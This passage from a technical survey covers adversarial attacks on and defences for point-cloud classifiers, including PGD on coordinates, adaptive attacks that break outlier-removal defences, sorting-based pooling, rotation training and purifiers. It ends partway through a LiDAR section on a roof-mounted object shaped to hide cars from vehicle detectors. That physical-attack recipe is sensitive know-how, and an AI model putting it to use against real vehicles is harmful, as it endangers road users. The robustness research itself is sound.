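B and A are thin matrices, so a rank-8 correction to a 768 by 768 matrix has 12,288 trainable numbers instead of 589,824. This limits how far the network can drift. GRACE adds a form of adversarial weight perturbation, allowing larger perturbations in the layers where the loss curves most sharply. It also penalises differences between the embeddings of a clean image, its attacked version, and the same image processed with the perturbed weights.

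GRACE, the method from Chopra and colleagues, changed the weights by only 9%. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the model averaged 57.0% accuracy on shifted versions of the dataset, nearly matching the original CLIP's 57.4%. Its accuracy on ImageNet under PGD at 4/255 was only 22.4%, and a stronger attack could lower it further.

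## Point-cloud classifiers trained against moved points

A point cloud is a set of points in 3D space with no fixed grid, so an attacker can move the points themselves, whereas an attacker can only change the values of a photograph's pixels. According to Naderi and Bajić (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, many safety-critical systems use point clouds because scanners produce them directly and they capture shapes precisely.

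### PointNet and the datasets

The points in a cloud have no natural order. Two files that list a chair's points in different orders describe the same chair, so a classifier should give the same answer for both. *PointNet* (2016) describes a network with this property, on which many later ones build. It works in three steps:

1. The same small network processes each point separately and turns its three coordinates into 1,024 numbers, called features.
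2. For each feature, a pooling step keeps only the largest value found at any point.
3. The final layers turn the 1,024 pooled values into class scores.

For example, if a feature has the values 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 at three points, max pooling returns 0.9 whatever order the points are in. A sum or a median would not depend on the order either.

Most experiments use ModelNet40, which contains 12,311 computer-designed objects in 40 classes, with 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. Researchers typically sample 1,024 points from each object and scale the coordinates to lie between −1 and 1. ScanObjectNN is harder because its 2,902 objects in 15 classes come from scans of real scenes, where other things partly hide them. *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* (Sun, Koenig and colleagues, 2020) reports that people could not recognise some of these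 objects even before an attack.

### PGD on coordinates

PGD works as it does on images, except that it changes point coordinates instead of pixel values and keeps each one within ε of its original value. A cloud of 1,024 points has 3,072 coordinates, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has pixel values.

The usual budget is ε = 0.05. If a point on a chair leg has a height of −0.40, the attacker can place it anywhere from −0.45 to −0.35. Its other two coordinates can also change by up to 0.05 each, so the point can move as far as 0.087.

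A change of 0.05 is 2.5% of a coordinate's full range, slightly less than the 3.1% that a budget of 8/255 allows for a pixel value. Jiachen Sun, Koenig and colleagues chose 0.05 by judgement because no study had measured how much displacement people tolerate. *Adversarially Robust 3D Point Cloud Recognition Using Self-Supervisions*, a 2021 paper also led by Sun, described clouds attacked at this budget as being at the edge of what people classify correctly.

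### The claim that point clouds are easier to defend

Liu, Yu and Su (2019) concluded in *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* that point-cloud classifiers are easy to attack but easier to defend than image classifiers. They trained PointNet on 16 ModelNet40 classes with clearly different shapes. For adversarial training, they averaged the loss on each clean cloud with the loss on a version altered by a one-step attack, which had an L2 limit for the whole cloud. They also tried a defence that discards points unusually far from their ten nearest neighbours.

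The table gives error rates on clouds that the undefended network had classified correctly before the attack.

| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Removing outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| One step, L2 budget for the whole cloud | 39.8% | 7.3% | 4.6% |
| Ten steps, L2 budget for the whole cloud | 74.2% | 37.1% | 16.2% |
| Ten steps, each moving every point equally far | 64.5% | 59.1% | 19.7% |

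Adversarial training with an L2 attack on the whole cloud worked well against that attack but poorly against one that moved every point slightly, because the L2 attack moves a few influential points a long way. Removing outliers appeared to work much better, but the attacks were not designed to get around the removal step.

Sun, Koenig and colleagues ran the missing test in 2020 on DUP-Net, a published defence that discards outliers in a similar way and then uses a second network to fill the cloud up to 2,048 points. Its developers had attacked only the classifier behind these two steps. Such an attack reduced the accuracy of an unprotected PointNet to 0% but left DUP-Net at 84.5%, close to its clean accuracy of 86.3%.

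Discarding a point is a yes-or-no decision with no useful derivative, so it masks the gradient. At each step, the adaptive attack finds which points DUP-Net would keep, treats that choice as fixed, and computes the gradient through those points. It reduced DUP-Net's accuracy to 0.0%.

That attack had no fixed budget, and its average change had an L2 length of 1.62, about twice the original attack's 0.77. But PGD with a fixed budget was almost as effective. DUP-Net's accuracy fell to 5.4% at ε = 0.01, a fifth of the usual budget, and to 0.8% at 0.05.

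A second defence, GvG-PointNet++, trains each local part of the network to predict the object's centre and discards the parts whose predictions are far off. Its developers had tested it with a PGD attack that only maximised the classification loss. Sun, Koenig and colleagues instead attacked the centre predictions, so that the network discarded most of its features. At an L∞ budget of 0.05, accuracy fell to 0.0%, compared with 5.4% under the original loss. The case for point clouds being easier to defend had therefore rested largely on attacks that did not target the defence.

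### How pooling limits adversarial training

With those defences broken, Sun, Koenig and colleagues turned to adversarial training itself. They trained on PGD-7 examples at ε = 0.05, using only the attacked clouds, and tested with PGD-200 at the same budget. They kept the rest of PointNet the same and changed only the pooling step. These are the results on ModelNet40:

| Pooling | Clean accuracy | PGD-200 accuracy |
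|---|---|---|
| Maximum (the standard choice) | 80.5% | 16.1% |
| Sum | 76.3% | 25.1% |
| Median | 84.6% | 7.5% |
| Attention, best of three versions | 73.9% | 25.4% |
| FSPool (sorting) | 82.8% | 29.8% |
| SoftPool (sorting) | 79.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSym (sorting) | 82.7% | 33.6% |

Max pooling makes adversarial training harder because it sends each feature's gradient only to the point with the highest value. If three points have feature values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the first receives the whole gradient, since small changes to the other two don't affect the maximum. In a cloud of 1,024 points, the other 1,023 contribute nothing to what the network learns about that feature. If the attack lowers the first value to 0.6, the whole gradient goes to the second point. Training therefore gets little information from each cloud, and that information changes abruptly.

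Median pooling fails earlier, during the attack. Moving a few points to extreme positions hardly affects a median. The median of the three values is 0.7, and raising 0.9 to 5 would leave it there. An attacker therefore has to shift many points to move the median far, but the gradient again reaches only the point in the middle, and moving that point soon puts another in its place. PGD needs many more steps to raise the loss, so seven steps produce weak training examples. In a related test, the accuracy of a network with median pooling was still falling after 1,000 attack steps, while the results for most other types of pooling had settled after about 200.

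Sum pooling gives every point an equal share of the gradient, which makes learning smoother. However, every moved point also affects the result equally, and the network becomes less accurate on clean clouds. Attention pooling learns how much weight to give each point. In the versions tested, this weight was the same or nearly the same for all of a point's features, and attention pooling performed much like sum pooling.

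### Sorting instead of taking the maximum

Sorting-based pooling keeps all the values. For each feature, it arranges the values from largest to smallest and applies a learned weight to each position. Since sorting removes the original order, the result does not depend on how the file lists the points. In FSPool, the pooled value of feature j is

gⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ · (i-th largest value of feature j)

With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the three values in the example give 0.45 + 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.70, and the points receive gradients in proportion to their weights. Weights of 1, 0 and 0 would reproduce max pooling and three equal weights would reproduce a sum, so training can produce something between the two.

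DeepSym, a method by Sun, Koenig and colleagues, replaces the weighted sum with a five-layer network that takes the sorted list and returns one number. All features share this network, which keeps it small. DeepSym also transforms the features before sorting, because the preceding ReLU sets about half of them to zero and the resulting ties make the sorting unstable. The complete classifier has 1.41 million parameters, compared with 0.82 million for max pooling and 1.86 million for FSPool. Classifying an object takes 3.1 milliseconds instead of 2.2.

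DeepSym doubled PointNet's robust accuracy but brought smaller gains in two related networks. It raised accuracy under PGD-200 attacks from 21.8% to 26.9% in DeepSets and from 21.5% to 31.4% in DSS. On PointNet, DeepSym beat the best older sorting method by only 3.5 points, so most of its advantage over max pooling comes from sorting rather than from the deeper network.

Testing with only a weak attack would have hidden DeepSym's advantage. In a separate comparison, PointNet scored 72.8% with max pooling and 61.4% with DeepSym under the single-step FGSM attack. Under a 200-step attack, it scored 24.3% with max pooling and 52.5% with DeepSym.

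### The 47.0% result

DeepSym's robust accuracy was 33.6% with PGD-7 training and 47.0% with PGD-20 training, and the 2020 study's abstract reports the higher figure. With PGD-20 training, max pooling reached about 18.5% and SoftPool about 40.5%. The extra attack steps added 13 points to DeepSym but only 2 to max pooling, which fits the explanation that max pooling prevents the network from learning much from the attacks used in training.

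In another experiment, Sun, Koenig and colleagues simplified the task by removing the random object rotations from PointNet's standard training code, since they were not testing resistance to rotation. The existing pooling methods scored higher in this run, which used PGD-7, but DeepSym still led by 13.6 points. Scores on point clouds therefore depend heavily on the number of attack steps and on whether training included rotations, so 47.0% is not comparable with the figures in the table.

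The improvement was smaller on real scans. After training with one-step attacks on ScanObjectNN, PointNet had 16.8% robust accuracy with max pooling and 22.8% with DeepSym.

### Solving puzzles before adversarial training

The 2021 study looked for robustness in the training tasks. In self-supervised learning, a network practises on a task whose answers come from the data, so nobody has to label anything. Sun, Cao and colleagues compared three such tasks:

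- **Rotation:** the network predicts by which of several set angles the object has turned.
- **Jigsaw:** the developer cuts the cloud into 27 or 64 small cubes and shuffles them, and the network predicts which cube each point came from.
- **Reconstruction:** the network compresses the cloud and rebuilds it.

The network first trains on one of these tasks, with or without attacks on the task's own loss. It then goes through ordinary adversarial training as a classifier. The researchers trained three architectures with PGD-7 and tested them with PGD-200, both at ε = 0.05. PointNet processes points separately until the pooling step. DGCNN repeatedly combines each point's features with those of its nearest neighbours. PCT is a transformer, in which every point can influence every other.

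The table shows clean accuracy followed by PGD-200 accuracy. The jigsaw version used 27 cubes and attacked the network during both stages.

| Data | Network | Adversarial training alone | Jigsaw first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40 | PointNet | 87.7% / 37.9% | 88.2% / 52.1% |
| ModelNet40 | DGCNN | 90.6% / 62.0% | 89.6% / 65.8% |
| ModelNet40 | PCT | 89.7% / 49.1% | 89.8% / 51.3% |
| ScanObjectNN | PointNet | 69.9% / 23.7% | 69.0% / 24.8% |
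| ScanObjectNN | DGCNN | 74.4% / 30.9% | 77.5% / 41.3% |
| ScanObjectNN | PCT | 72.4% / 20.5% | 72.5% / 26.3% |

PointNet's starting score of 37.9% is higher than DeepSym's 33.6% from the year before, but the two studies trained differently, so the gap does not show that DeepSym is useless. The 2021 recipe lowers the learning rate in steps, which together with other adjustments raised PointNet's robust accuracy by 4 points. It also randomly alters the training data, mainly with small shifts.

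Jigsaw pretraining improved PointNet by 14 percentage points on ModelNet40 but only 1 on ScanObjectNN, while DGCNN gained most on ScanObjectNN's real scans. Attacking the jigsaw puzzles during pretraining made little difference for PointNet on ModelNet40, where pretraining without attacks reached up to 50.9%. Pretraining lasted 250 epochs, as long as the adversarial training that followed, so some of the gain may come from the additional training.

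Sun, Cao and colleagues attribute both DGCNN's lead and the jigsaw's success to local features, which in a point cloud describe how smooth a small piece of surface is. A network that has learned what a plausible piece looks like can correct for a few displaced points before they affect the classification. In PCT, a displaced point can affect the features of all the others.

The timing of the puzzle also matters. Training PCT on classification and a rotation or jigsaw puzzle at the same time lowered its robust accuracy on ModelNet40 from 49.1% to between 40.9% and 44.3%. Rotating a point cloud changes the coordinates that the network receives, whereas rotating a photograph leaves the colours of its pixels unchanged. The two tasks therefore train the shared network to fit different kinds of input.

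Networks pretrained on different puzzles also have different weaknesses, so attacks on one often fail against another. Combining the outputs of three networks, one per puzzle, raised robust accuracy on ModelNet40 to 53.5% for PointNet, 69.4% for DGCNN and 57.9% for PCT, even when PGD attacked the whole combination. This requires running three networks for every object.

### Labelling the parts of an object

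Networks that divide an object into parts were easier to protect than networks that name the object. Sun, Cao and colleagues used ShapeNetPart, where the network labels each point as, for example, part of a chair's seat, back, arm or leg. PGD reduced an undefended PointNet's score from 83.2 to 32.5 mIoU, but cut classification accuracy on ModelNet40 to almost zero. Adversarial training raised the segmentation score under attack to 62.7, and DGCNN with jigsaw pretraining reached 70.3.

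This is probably because all the objects in this dataset face the same way. Chair legs are nearly always in the lower half of the cloud, and the network also receives the object's class as an input. An attacker who can change a coordinate by only 0.05 cannot move many leg points to where a seat would be. A scanner that captures objects from every side would not provide this consistent orientation.

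### Adversarial training without labels

Jigsaw pretraining still needs labels in its second stage, when the attacks target the classifier. In *PointACL*, Huang, An and colleagues (2022) tried to learn robust features without labels. Their method builds on contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to two random variations of the same object and different features to different objects. To create an attack, they move the points to change the network's features as much as possible, as measured by KL divergence. They then train the network to match the features of the attacked and ordinary versions.

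PointACL also trains on a reduced cloud that keeps the points where the surface changes direction most sharply, such as edges and corners. After this stage, the developer freezes the network and uses labels only to train one final layer. The ModelNet40 results below are for 7-step attacks at ε = 0.01:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive learning without attacks | 86.3% | 4.0% |
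| PointACL without the reduced cloud | 82.3% | 24.3% |
| PointACL | 80.7% | 27.5% |
| Adversarial training with labels | 82.5% | 44.5% |

PointACL is much more robust than ordinary contrastive learning, but adversarial training with labels does better on both measures, so PointACL makes sense mainly when labels are scarce. The budget is also only a fifth of the one in Sun's studies.

*PointCAT* (2022) keeps the labels but replaces the gradient attack with a second network, which learns to generate harmful noise while the classifier learns to resist it. If this network is poor at finding the classifier's weaknesses, the classifier will be poorly protected, as with any weak attack used in training.

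### Doubts about the scores, and an alternative

*A Critical Revisit of Adversarial Robustness in 3D Point Cloud Recognition*, a later paper from Sun's group (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2023), reports that adversarially trained point-cloud networks suffer from gradient masking and are much less robust under strong attacks. The 2020 study had checked for gradient masking and found that black-box attacks succeeded less often than white-box ones, as expected when gradients are not masked. However, it had left DGCNN out of its training experiments, on the grounds that choosing nearest neighbours is not differentiable and can make adversarial training ineffective. DGCNN was the most robust network in the 2021 study and kept its lead under several other attacks, including a version of AutoAttack, but its scores are still best read as upper bounds on its robustness.

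PointDP (2023) uses a diffusion model to clean each cloud before classification and does not have to be trained against a particular attack. Its developers tested it with sixteen attacks, some of them adaptive, and report 12.6% to 40.3% better robustness than earlier methods. 3D-ANC (2025) tries to separate the classes more clearly in the network's feature space.

Alonso, Li and Li (2026), in *Beyond Defenses*, also avoid attacks during training. They argue that point-cloud networks react too strongly to changes that leave the surface's shape almost intact, such as a slightly different choice of sample points. Their method, MAPR, first adds information to each point about the curvature of the surface and the density of points around it. It then compares the network's prediction p for a cloud X with its prediction q for a slightly rotated and randomly jittered copy X′:

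loss = L(θ, X, y) + λ · D(p, q) / ( ‖Φ(X) − Φ(X′)‖² + c )

Here Φ is the added shape information, D is a symmetric version of the KL divergence, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If D is 0.2 and the squared change in Φ is 0.1, the ratio is about 2. If the squared change is 1 instead, the ratio is about 0.2. Training therefore penalizes the network most for changing its answer when the shape has hardly changed.

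Training with MAPR takes 2 to 2.5 times as long as ordinary training, much less than training with 20 attack steps would take. Alonso and colleagues tested it on five architectures. The first three result columns give average accuracy over eight attacks on ModelNet40. The last two give MAPR's accuracy under white-box PGD-20 with an L∞ budget and under attacks transferred from a group of other networks.

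| Network | Ordinary | Adversarial training | MAPR | MAPR, PGD-20 | MAPR, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 37.9% | 44.2% | 53.1% | 32.8% | 23.1% |
| PointNet++ | 42.6% | 49.1% | 69.9% | 61.8% | 47.5% |
| DGCNN | 45.6% | 66.0% | 65.7% | 50.2% | 47.2% |
| CurveNet | 66.2% | 71.5% | 74.1% | 69.5% | 66.0% |
| PointMLP | 42.9% | 56.6% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 50.9% |

MAPR has the higher average on four of the five networks, but the comparison favours it. The adversarially trained networks were trained on L2 attacks of size 0.05, and clean clouds made up half of the loss. If that limit applies to the whole cloud of 2,048 points, an attack spread evenly could move each point by only about 0.001. Training against L∞ attacks on the coordinates, as in both of Sun's training studies, would be a stronger baseline.

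In the last two columns, transferred attacks did more damage than white-box PGD on all five MAPR networks, which is a warning sign that the white-box attack failed. The same happened on three of the five networks with ordinary training, including an undefended CurveNet that kept 63.9% accuracy under PGD-20, so a weak PGD attack is probably part of the explanation. MAPR may also mask gradients, because it computes its shape information from a graph of nearest neighbours, whose connections change abruptly when points move.

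On ScanObjectNN, MAPR's advantage over adversarial training shrank to 1 to 9 points on the same four networks, and MAPR was 2 points behind on DGCNN. No MAPR network kept more than 27% accuracy on these real scans under white-box PGD-20 with an L∞ budget.

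## Point-cloud classifiers trained against added, dropped and rotated points

The adversarially trained networks in the previous section learned from point clouds in which each point was shifted slightly. An attacker can also add or delete points or rotate the whole object, and most of these changes fall outside the perturbation set those networks trained on.

### Adding, dropping and rotating

An adding attack inserts new points at positions the attacker chooses. A dropping attack deletes some points without moving the rest. A rotation attack turns the whole cloud about its centre, which keeps every distance between points the same.

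Adding or dropping points affects PointNet through its max pooling. In the earlier example, a feature had the values 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 at three points, which pool to 0.9. Dropping the first point lowers the pooled value to 0.7, but dropping either of the others changes nothing. Adding a point where the feature is 1.5 raises the pooled value to 1.5. Dropping points can only lower pooled values and adding points can only raise them, while moving a point can do either.

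A dropping attack therefore has to find the points that most affect the classification. Deletion has no gradient, but moving a point to the centre of the cloud changes the shape in a similar way. An attacker can therefore score each point by how fast the loss rises as the point moves inwards, then delete the points with the highest scores. According to Naderi and Bajić, the popular versions drop 100 or 200 points.

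The L2 and L∞ norms can't measure the effect of adding or dropping points because they only compare clouds with the same number of points. Researchers instead take each point in the attacked cloud and find the squared distance to the nearest original point. The Hausdorff distance is the largest of these values, and the Chamfer distance is their sum or average. If an attacker adds 100 points to a cloud of 1,024, each 0.1 away from its nearest original point, the Hausdorff distance is 0.01 and the average Chamfer distance is about 0.0009. Measured in this direction, both distances are zero when an attacker only drops points, so benchmarks limit the number of deleted points instead.

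Even a small rotation can exceed the usual budget for moving points. When an object turns by 5 degrees, a point 0.8 from the axis moves by 0.07, which can change one of its coordinates by more than the 0.05 allowed in the previous section.

### ART-Point

A developer can train on randomly rotated objects, but random rotations are often easy ones. Wang, Yang and Tao (2022), in *ART-Point*, search for the worst rotation instead:

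min over θ of E[ max over R of L(θ, Rx, y) ]

Here R is any rotation in three dimensions. The attack has only three numbers to choose, the angles about the x, y and z axes, and works as follows:

1. Turn the object by random starting angles.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the points' coordinates, and convert it into one slope for each angle.
3. Turn the object one step about the axis with the steepest slope, in the direction that raises the loss.
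4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for ten steps in total.

For the z axis, the slope is

∂L/∂φ = Σᵢ ( xᵢ · ∂L/∂yᵢ − yᵢ · ∂L/∂xᵢ )

For example, a point at x = 0.8, y = 0.2 whose gradient is 0.1 in x and 0.5 in y contributes 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.38. The attacker adds up the contributions of all the points to find which way to turn the object.

When Wang and colleagues trained directly on the rotated objects, the network overfitted, which they blame on label leaking. They therefore store the angles in a pool, sorted by class, and give each training object a rotation found for some object of the same class. They fill the pool by attacking PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN once each, and then retrain the target network. This is adversarial retraining, because they don't attack the network again as it learns. Using a stored set is probably less of a weakness here than for pixels, since a rotation has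 only three angles and thousands of stored rotations can cover them fairly well.

The table gives accuracy on ModelNet40. In the clean test set, the objects keep their original orientation.

| Network | Training rotations | Clean | Random rotations | Rotation attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | Random | 76.7% | 74.4% | 55.6% |
| PointNet | ART-Point | 85.5% | 84.3% | 85.6% |
| PointNet++ | Random | 82.3% | 80.1% | 58.9% |
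| PointNet++ | ART-Point | 88.6% | 87.5% | 90.1% |
| DGCNN | Random | 87.6% | 85.7% | 65.6% |
| DGCNN | ART-Point | 91.3% | 90.5% | 91.5% |

ART-Point improved every result, and training against stronger attacks helped. PointNet's accuracy on randomly rotated point clouds was 81.5% after training with a one-step attack and 84.3% after training with a ten-step attack.

The results in the last column are doubtful, however. The attacker can choose any rotation, so the attack should reduce accuracy at least as much as a random rotation does, but all three ART-Point networks are more accurate under attack than under random rotations. This may be because the pool stores rotations by class, so an object's pose during training partly reveals its class. The network may then use pose to identify the class when the test attack produces similar poses.

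Wang and colleagues also report that the attack succeeded on 12.8%, 7.9% and 6.6% of objects against the three ART-Point networks, compared with at least 98.5% against networks trained without rotations. If these rates count only objects that the network classified correctly before the attack, as is usual, they imply accuracies of about 75%, 82% and 85%, which are lower than the figures in the table and more believable. A tester could check which figures are right by trying thousands of rotations on each object, since a rotation has only three angles to vary.

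Some networks resist rotation by design, either because they take only distances and angles between points as input or because their internal features rotate with the object. VN-DGCNN, a network of the second kind, has 90.2% accuracy on clean, randomly rotated and attacked objects alike. DGCNN trained with ART-Point is 0.3 percentage points more accurate on randomly rotated objects and 1.1 more accurate on clean ones, but its resistance to rotation is shown by tests and not guaranteed by its design.

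### Hybrid training

In *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) train one network on several kinds of attack using hybrid training. This method divides the objects in each class equally among the attacks, so with three attacks and 900 chairs, each attack alters 300 chairs. This split prevents the type of attack from indicating an object's class. Hybrid training also needs only one attack per object, unlike training on the average or maximum loss over several norms.

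Ji and colleagues included examples from three attacks in the training data. These attacks were adding 200 points, dropping 300, and PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.20. They tested against 11 attacks with smaller limits of 100 added points, 200 dropped points, or an L∞ budget of 0.16 for moved points. The attacker worked on a substitute PointNet and knew nothing about the defence.

The table shows PointNet's accuracy under six of the attacks. KNN keeps moved points close to their neighbours, AOF changes the broad outline of the shape, and SIA slides points along the surface. The last column is for hybrid training combined with outlier removal and a network that reconstructs the surface.

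| Attack | No defence | Outlier removal | Hybrid training | All three defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 34.3% | 42.1% | 80.2% | 76.7% |
| Dropping | 59.6% | 57.9% | 77.6% | 80.8% |
| Adding | 71.8% | 86.1% | 83.4% | 87.3% |
| AOF | 54.5% | 68.5% | 73.3% | 81.6% |
| KNN | 45.1% | 80.1% | 64.7% | 85.5% |
| SIA | 31.4% | 63.2% | 53.1% | 76.3% |
| Mean of all 11 | 58.2% | 71.4% | 74.1% | 82.4% |

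Hybrid training helps by far the most against PGD, one of the attacks used in training. Against point dropping, it is about 20 percentage points more accurate than outlier removal, which slightly lowers accuracy because deleting more points can't fill the gaps left by the missing ones. Outlier removal works better than hybrid training against point adding, KNN and SIA.

The study's summary of hybrid training is more favourable, reporting a rise from 54.54% to 73.43% under AOF and from 31.40% to 76.26% under SIA. The 76.26% is probably a mistake. In the full results, it is the figure for all three defences combined, and hybrid training alone has 53.08%, close to its 52.80% on PointNet++. The conference version of *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* contains the same contradiction.

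Results for four of the eight networks also look wrong. With hybrid training, their scores under the KNN and AdvPC attacks match those of a different defence, IF-Defense, to the second decimal. Their accuracy under PGD is only 39% to 54%, compared with 77% to 81% for the other four. The published average of 79.35% for hybrid training across all eight networks is therefore unreliable.

### When mixing attacks doesn't help

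*APC* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared hybrid training with training on PGD alone. It used a different mix of attacks: KNN, dropping, and HiT, which hides its changes in geometrically complicated parts of the object. The table gives average accuracy under 11 attacks on ModelNet40. IF-Defense reconstructs the object's surface before classification, and APC is the defence the paper proposes.

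| Defence | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 41.4% | 14.6% |
| Outlier removal | 65.8% | 75.1% | 69.6% |
| IF-Defense | 80.6% | 82.3% | 81.4% |
| PGD training | 76.1% | 78.5% | 77.6% |
| Hybrid training | 80.1% | 83.3% | 76.7% |
| APC | 84.7% | 84.9% | 83.4% |

Hybrid training beats PGD training by 4 to 5 percentage points on the first two networks but is about 1 point worse on DGCNN, partly because the hybrid mix includes no attack that adds points. DGCNN's accuracy under added points was 78.4% with hybrid training and 87.3% with PGD training.

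DGCNN hardly improved even against the attacks used in hybrid training. Its accuracy rose by 0.2 percentage points under KNN, 0.1 under HiT and 1.5 under dropping, while PointNet gained between 11 and 16 percentage points on each. Jung and colleagues don't explain the difference.

Hybrid training also brought little benefit on the real scans of ScanObjectNN, where it mixed PGD, dropping and another attack that moves points. It was 2.6 percentage points worse than PGD training on PointNet, 2.7 worse on PointNet++ and 0.1 better on DGCNN. Adding attacks to the mix doesn't always improve the average, so developers need to check each network and dataset.

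### Learning to undo the attack

APC, short for Adversarial Point Counterattack, leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a small network to repair the cloud first. For each attacked cloud x′, the purifier does the following:

1. It computes features for each point from its position and its nearest neighbours.
2. It pools these into a description of the whole object and combines that with each point's own features.
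3. It outputs three numbers for each point, called the counter-perturbation C, and adds them to the point's coordinates.

The classifier then receives x′ + C. If an attack raises a point from a height of 0.40 to 0.46, the purifier might output −0.05 for that coordinate, which would lower the point to 0.41.

Jung and colleagues train the purifier on pairs of clean and attacked clouds with the loss

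L = L_ce + α · L_geo + β · L_sem

The first term is the classifier's cross-entropy on the repaired cloud. L_geo is the average squared distance from each repaired point to the nearest clean point. L_sem is the mean squared difference between the classifier's features for the repaired and clean clouds. The supplement to *APC* sets both weights to 5 for PointNet.

The purifier also benefits from training on several attacks. When Jung and colleagues trained it on one attack at a time, PointNet averaged 86.2% accuracy under the attack used in training but 74.8% under the others. Training on KNN, HiT and dropping together gave the 84.7% average in the table. Clean accuracy fell by only 1.0 to 2.7 points on the three networks.

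Hybrid training requires retraining every classifier, but a developer can put a finished purifier in front of a new classifier. DGCNN averaged 81.5% accuracy with a purifier trained with PointNet, 1.9 points lower than with one trained with DGCNN itself. The loss was larger when PointNet used a purifier trained with DGCNN, with accuracy falling from 84.7% to 77.2%. The purifier repairs one object in 0.002 seconds, compared with 3.2 seconds for IF-Defense.

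The purifier can move points but not create them, so it cannot restore those removed by a dropping attack. On PointNet++, its accuracy under dropping was 75.9%, compared with 84.1% for hybrid training. On ScanObjectNN, APC had the highest average on all three networks. IF-Defense did badly there and lowered PointNet's clean accuracy from 80.4% to 43.3%, probably because the scans are incomplete and its reconstruction network had learned from complete shapes.

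### Were the attacks aimed at the defences?

Ji and colleagues chose a fixed test, which reuses attacks made on an undefended network instead of adapting them to the defence. They reasoned that attackers of real systems rarely have access to the model. But attacks on point clouds often transfer poorly between networks. Ji and colleagues' undefended PointNet kept 85.6% accuracy against an attack called Perturb that was generated on a substitute network. Jung and colleagues used the same method with the undefended PointNet's own gradients, and accuracy fell to 0.0%. A high score in a fixed test may therefore be due as much to poor transfer as to the defence.

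Jung and colleagues call all their attacks white-box, but they don't say that they recomputed them against each defended network, and their results suggest they didn't. With outlier removal, PointNet's accuracy under 100-step PGD was 84.4%, only 1.9 percentage points below its clean accuracy with the same defence. Such a score can be badly misleading. The adaptive attack in the previous section reduced the accuracy of DUP-Net, which also starts by removing outliers, to zero.

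The results for adversarially trained networks are even harder to reconcile with a white-box attack. PointNet with PGD training had 86.0% accuracy under Perturb, slightly above its 85.9% on clean clouds. Perturb searches for the smallest change that fools the network, with no limit on its size, so it should nearly always succeed against the network it attacks. Athalye and colleagues listed the failure of an unlimited attack as one of their warning signs for images. The simplest explanation is that Jung and colleagues attacked each undefended classifier once and reused the resulting clouds to test every defence.

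*3D-ANC* reports much lower scores for the same kinds of defence. The table compares PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 in the two studies. IFGM is FGSM repeated over many steps.

| Attack | No defence, Jung and colleagues | No defence, *3D-ANC* | Adversarial training, Jung and colleagues | Adversarial training, *3D-ANC* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFGM | 12.5% | 1.6% | 86.0% | 15.1% |
| AdvPC | 0.0% | 17.6% | 76.2% | 4.9% |
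| KNN | 4.7% | 30.2% | 68.4% | 4.8% |
| Dropping | 36.1% | 65.0% | 59.1% | 36.3% |

In the results from *3D-ANC*, the adversarially trained network is less accurate than the undefended one under three of the four attacks. *3D-ANC* probably generated attacks for each network separately, because attacks made for the undefended network would usually work best on that network. The two studies are not exactly comparable, since they used different numbers of points and different attack settings, and may have trained their networks differently.

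Sun and colleagues also measured lower accuracy in 2021 when they aimed attacks at the trained network. With adversarial training alone, PointNet scored 37.9% and DGCNN 62.0% under PGD-200, compared with 85.8% and 87.1% under PGD for the PGD-trained versions in the comparison by Jung and colleagues.

Different budgets could explain some of this gap. Sun and colleagues let each coordinate change by up to 0.05. Jung and colleagues give a budget of 0.5 without naming the norm. If it is an L2 budget for the whole cloud, an attacker who spreads it evenly over 1,024 points can move each by only about 0.016. If it is an L∞ budget, each coordinate can change by a quarter of its full range, and it would be implausible for a working attack to leave accuracy above 85%.

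An adaptive test of APC would be straightforward to build. The purifier is an ordinary differentiable network, so an attacker can run PGD through the purifier and the classifier together. Jung and colleagues also remove outliers before the purifier runs, but Naderi and Bajić describe an attack for that step, called JGBA, which maximises

L(θ, X + δ, y) + λ · L(θ, S(X + δ), y)

where S removes the outliers and λ sets the weight of the second term. The attacked cloud then has to fool the classifier both before and after the removal. Jung and colleagues report no test that combines the two, so the 84.7% average shows how well APC repairs attacks made without knowledge of it.

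## LiDAR perception for vehicles

The point-cloud classifiers in the last two sections receive one object at a time, scaled to a standard size, but a vehicle's LiDAR scan covers a whole street. One network may have to find every car, pedestrian and cyclist in the scan, another may label each point, and a third may estimate how far the vehicle has moved.

### What an attacker can change in a scan

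A LiDAR sensor sends out laser pulses at fixed angles and measures the distance to whatever reflects them. The beams spread apart with distance, so the number of points on an object falls roughly with the square of its distance. A car that returns 400 points at 10 metres returns about 25 at 40 metres.

The fixed angles also limit attackers, because a real sensor can only report points along its beams. An attacker would have to edit the data file to move a point anywhere else. Without access to the vehicle, an attacker can place an object in the scene, cover a surface with material that absorbs the laser light, or shine another laser at the sensor. *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (Tu, Ren and colleagues, 2020) uses a placed object, partly because laser devices are harder to set up and it is difficult to make them produce consistent points as the sensor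 moves.

### An object on a car roof

They searched for a single shape that hides any car when it sits on the roof. The attack works as follows:

1. Start with a roughly spherical object whose surface has 162 adjustable corner points. Each must stay within 0.7 metres of the centre along both horizontal axes and within 0.5 metres vertically.
2. Place the object on a car in a recorded scan and calculate where the sensor's beams would hit it.
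3. Add these points to the scan and run the detector.
4. Change the shape to lower the detector's confidence in every box that overlaps the car.
5. Repeat this across all the cars in the training data, so that the same shape works on all of them.

The attack minimises

Σ −IoU(b, b*) · ln(1 − s)

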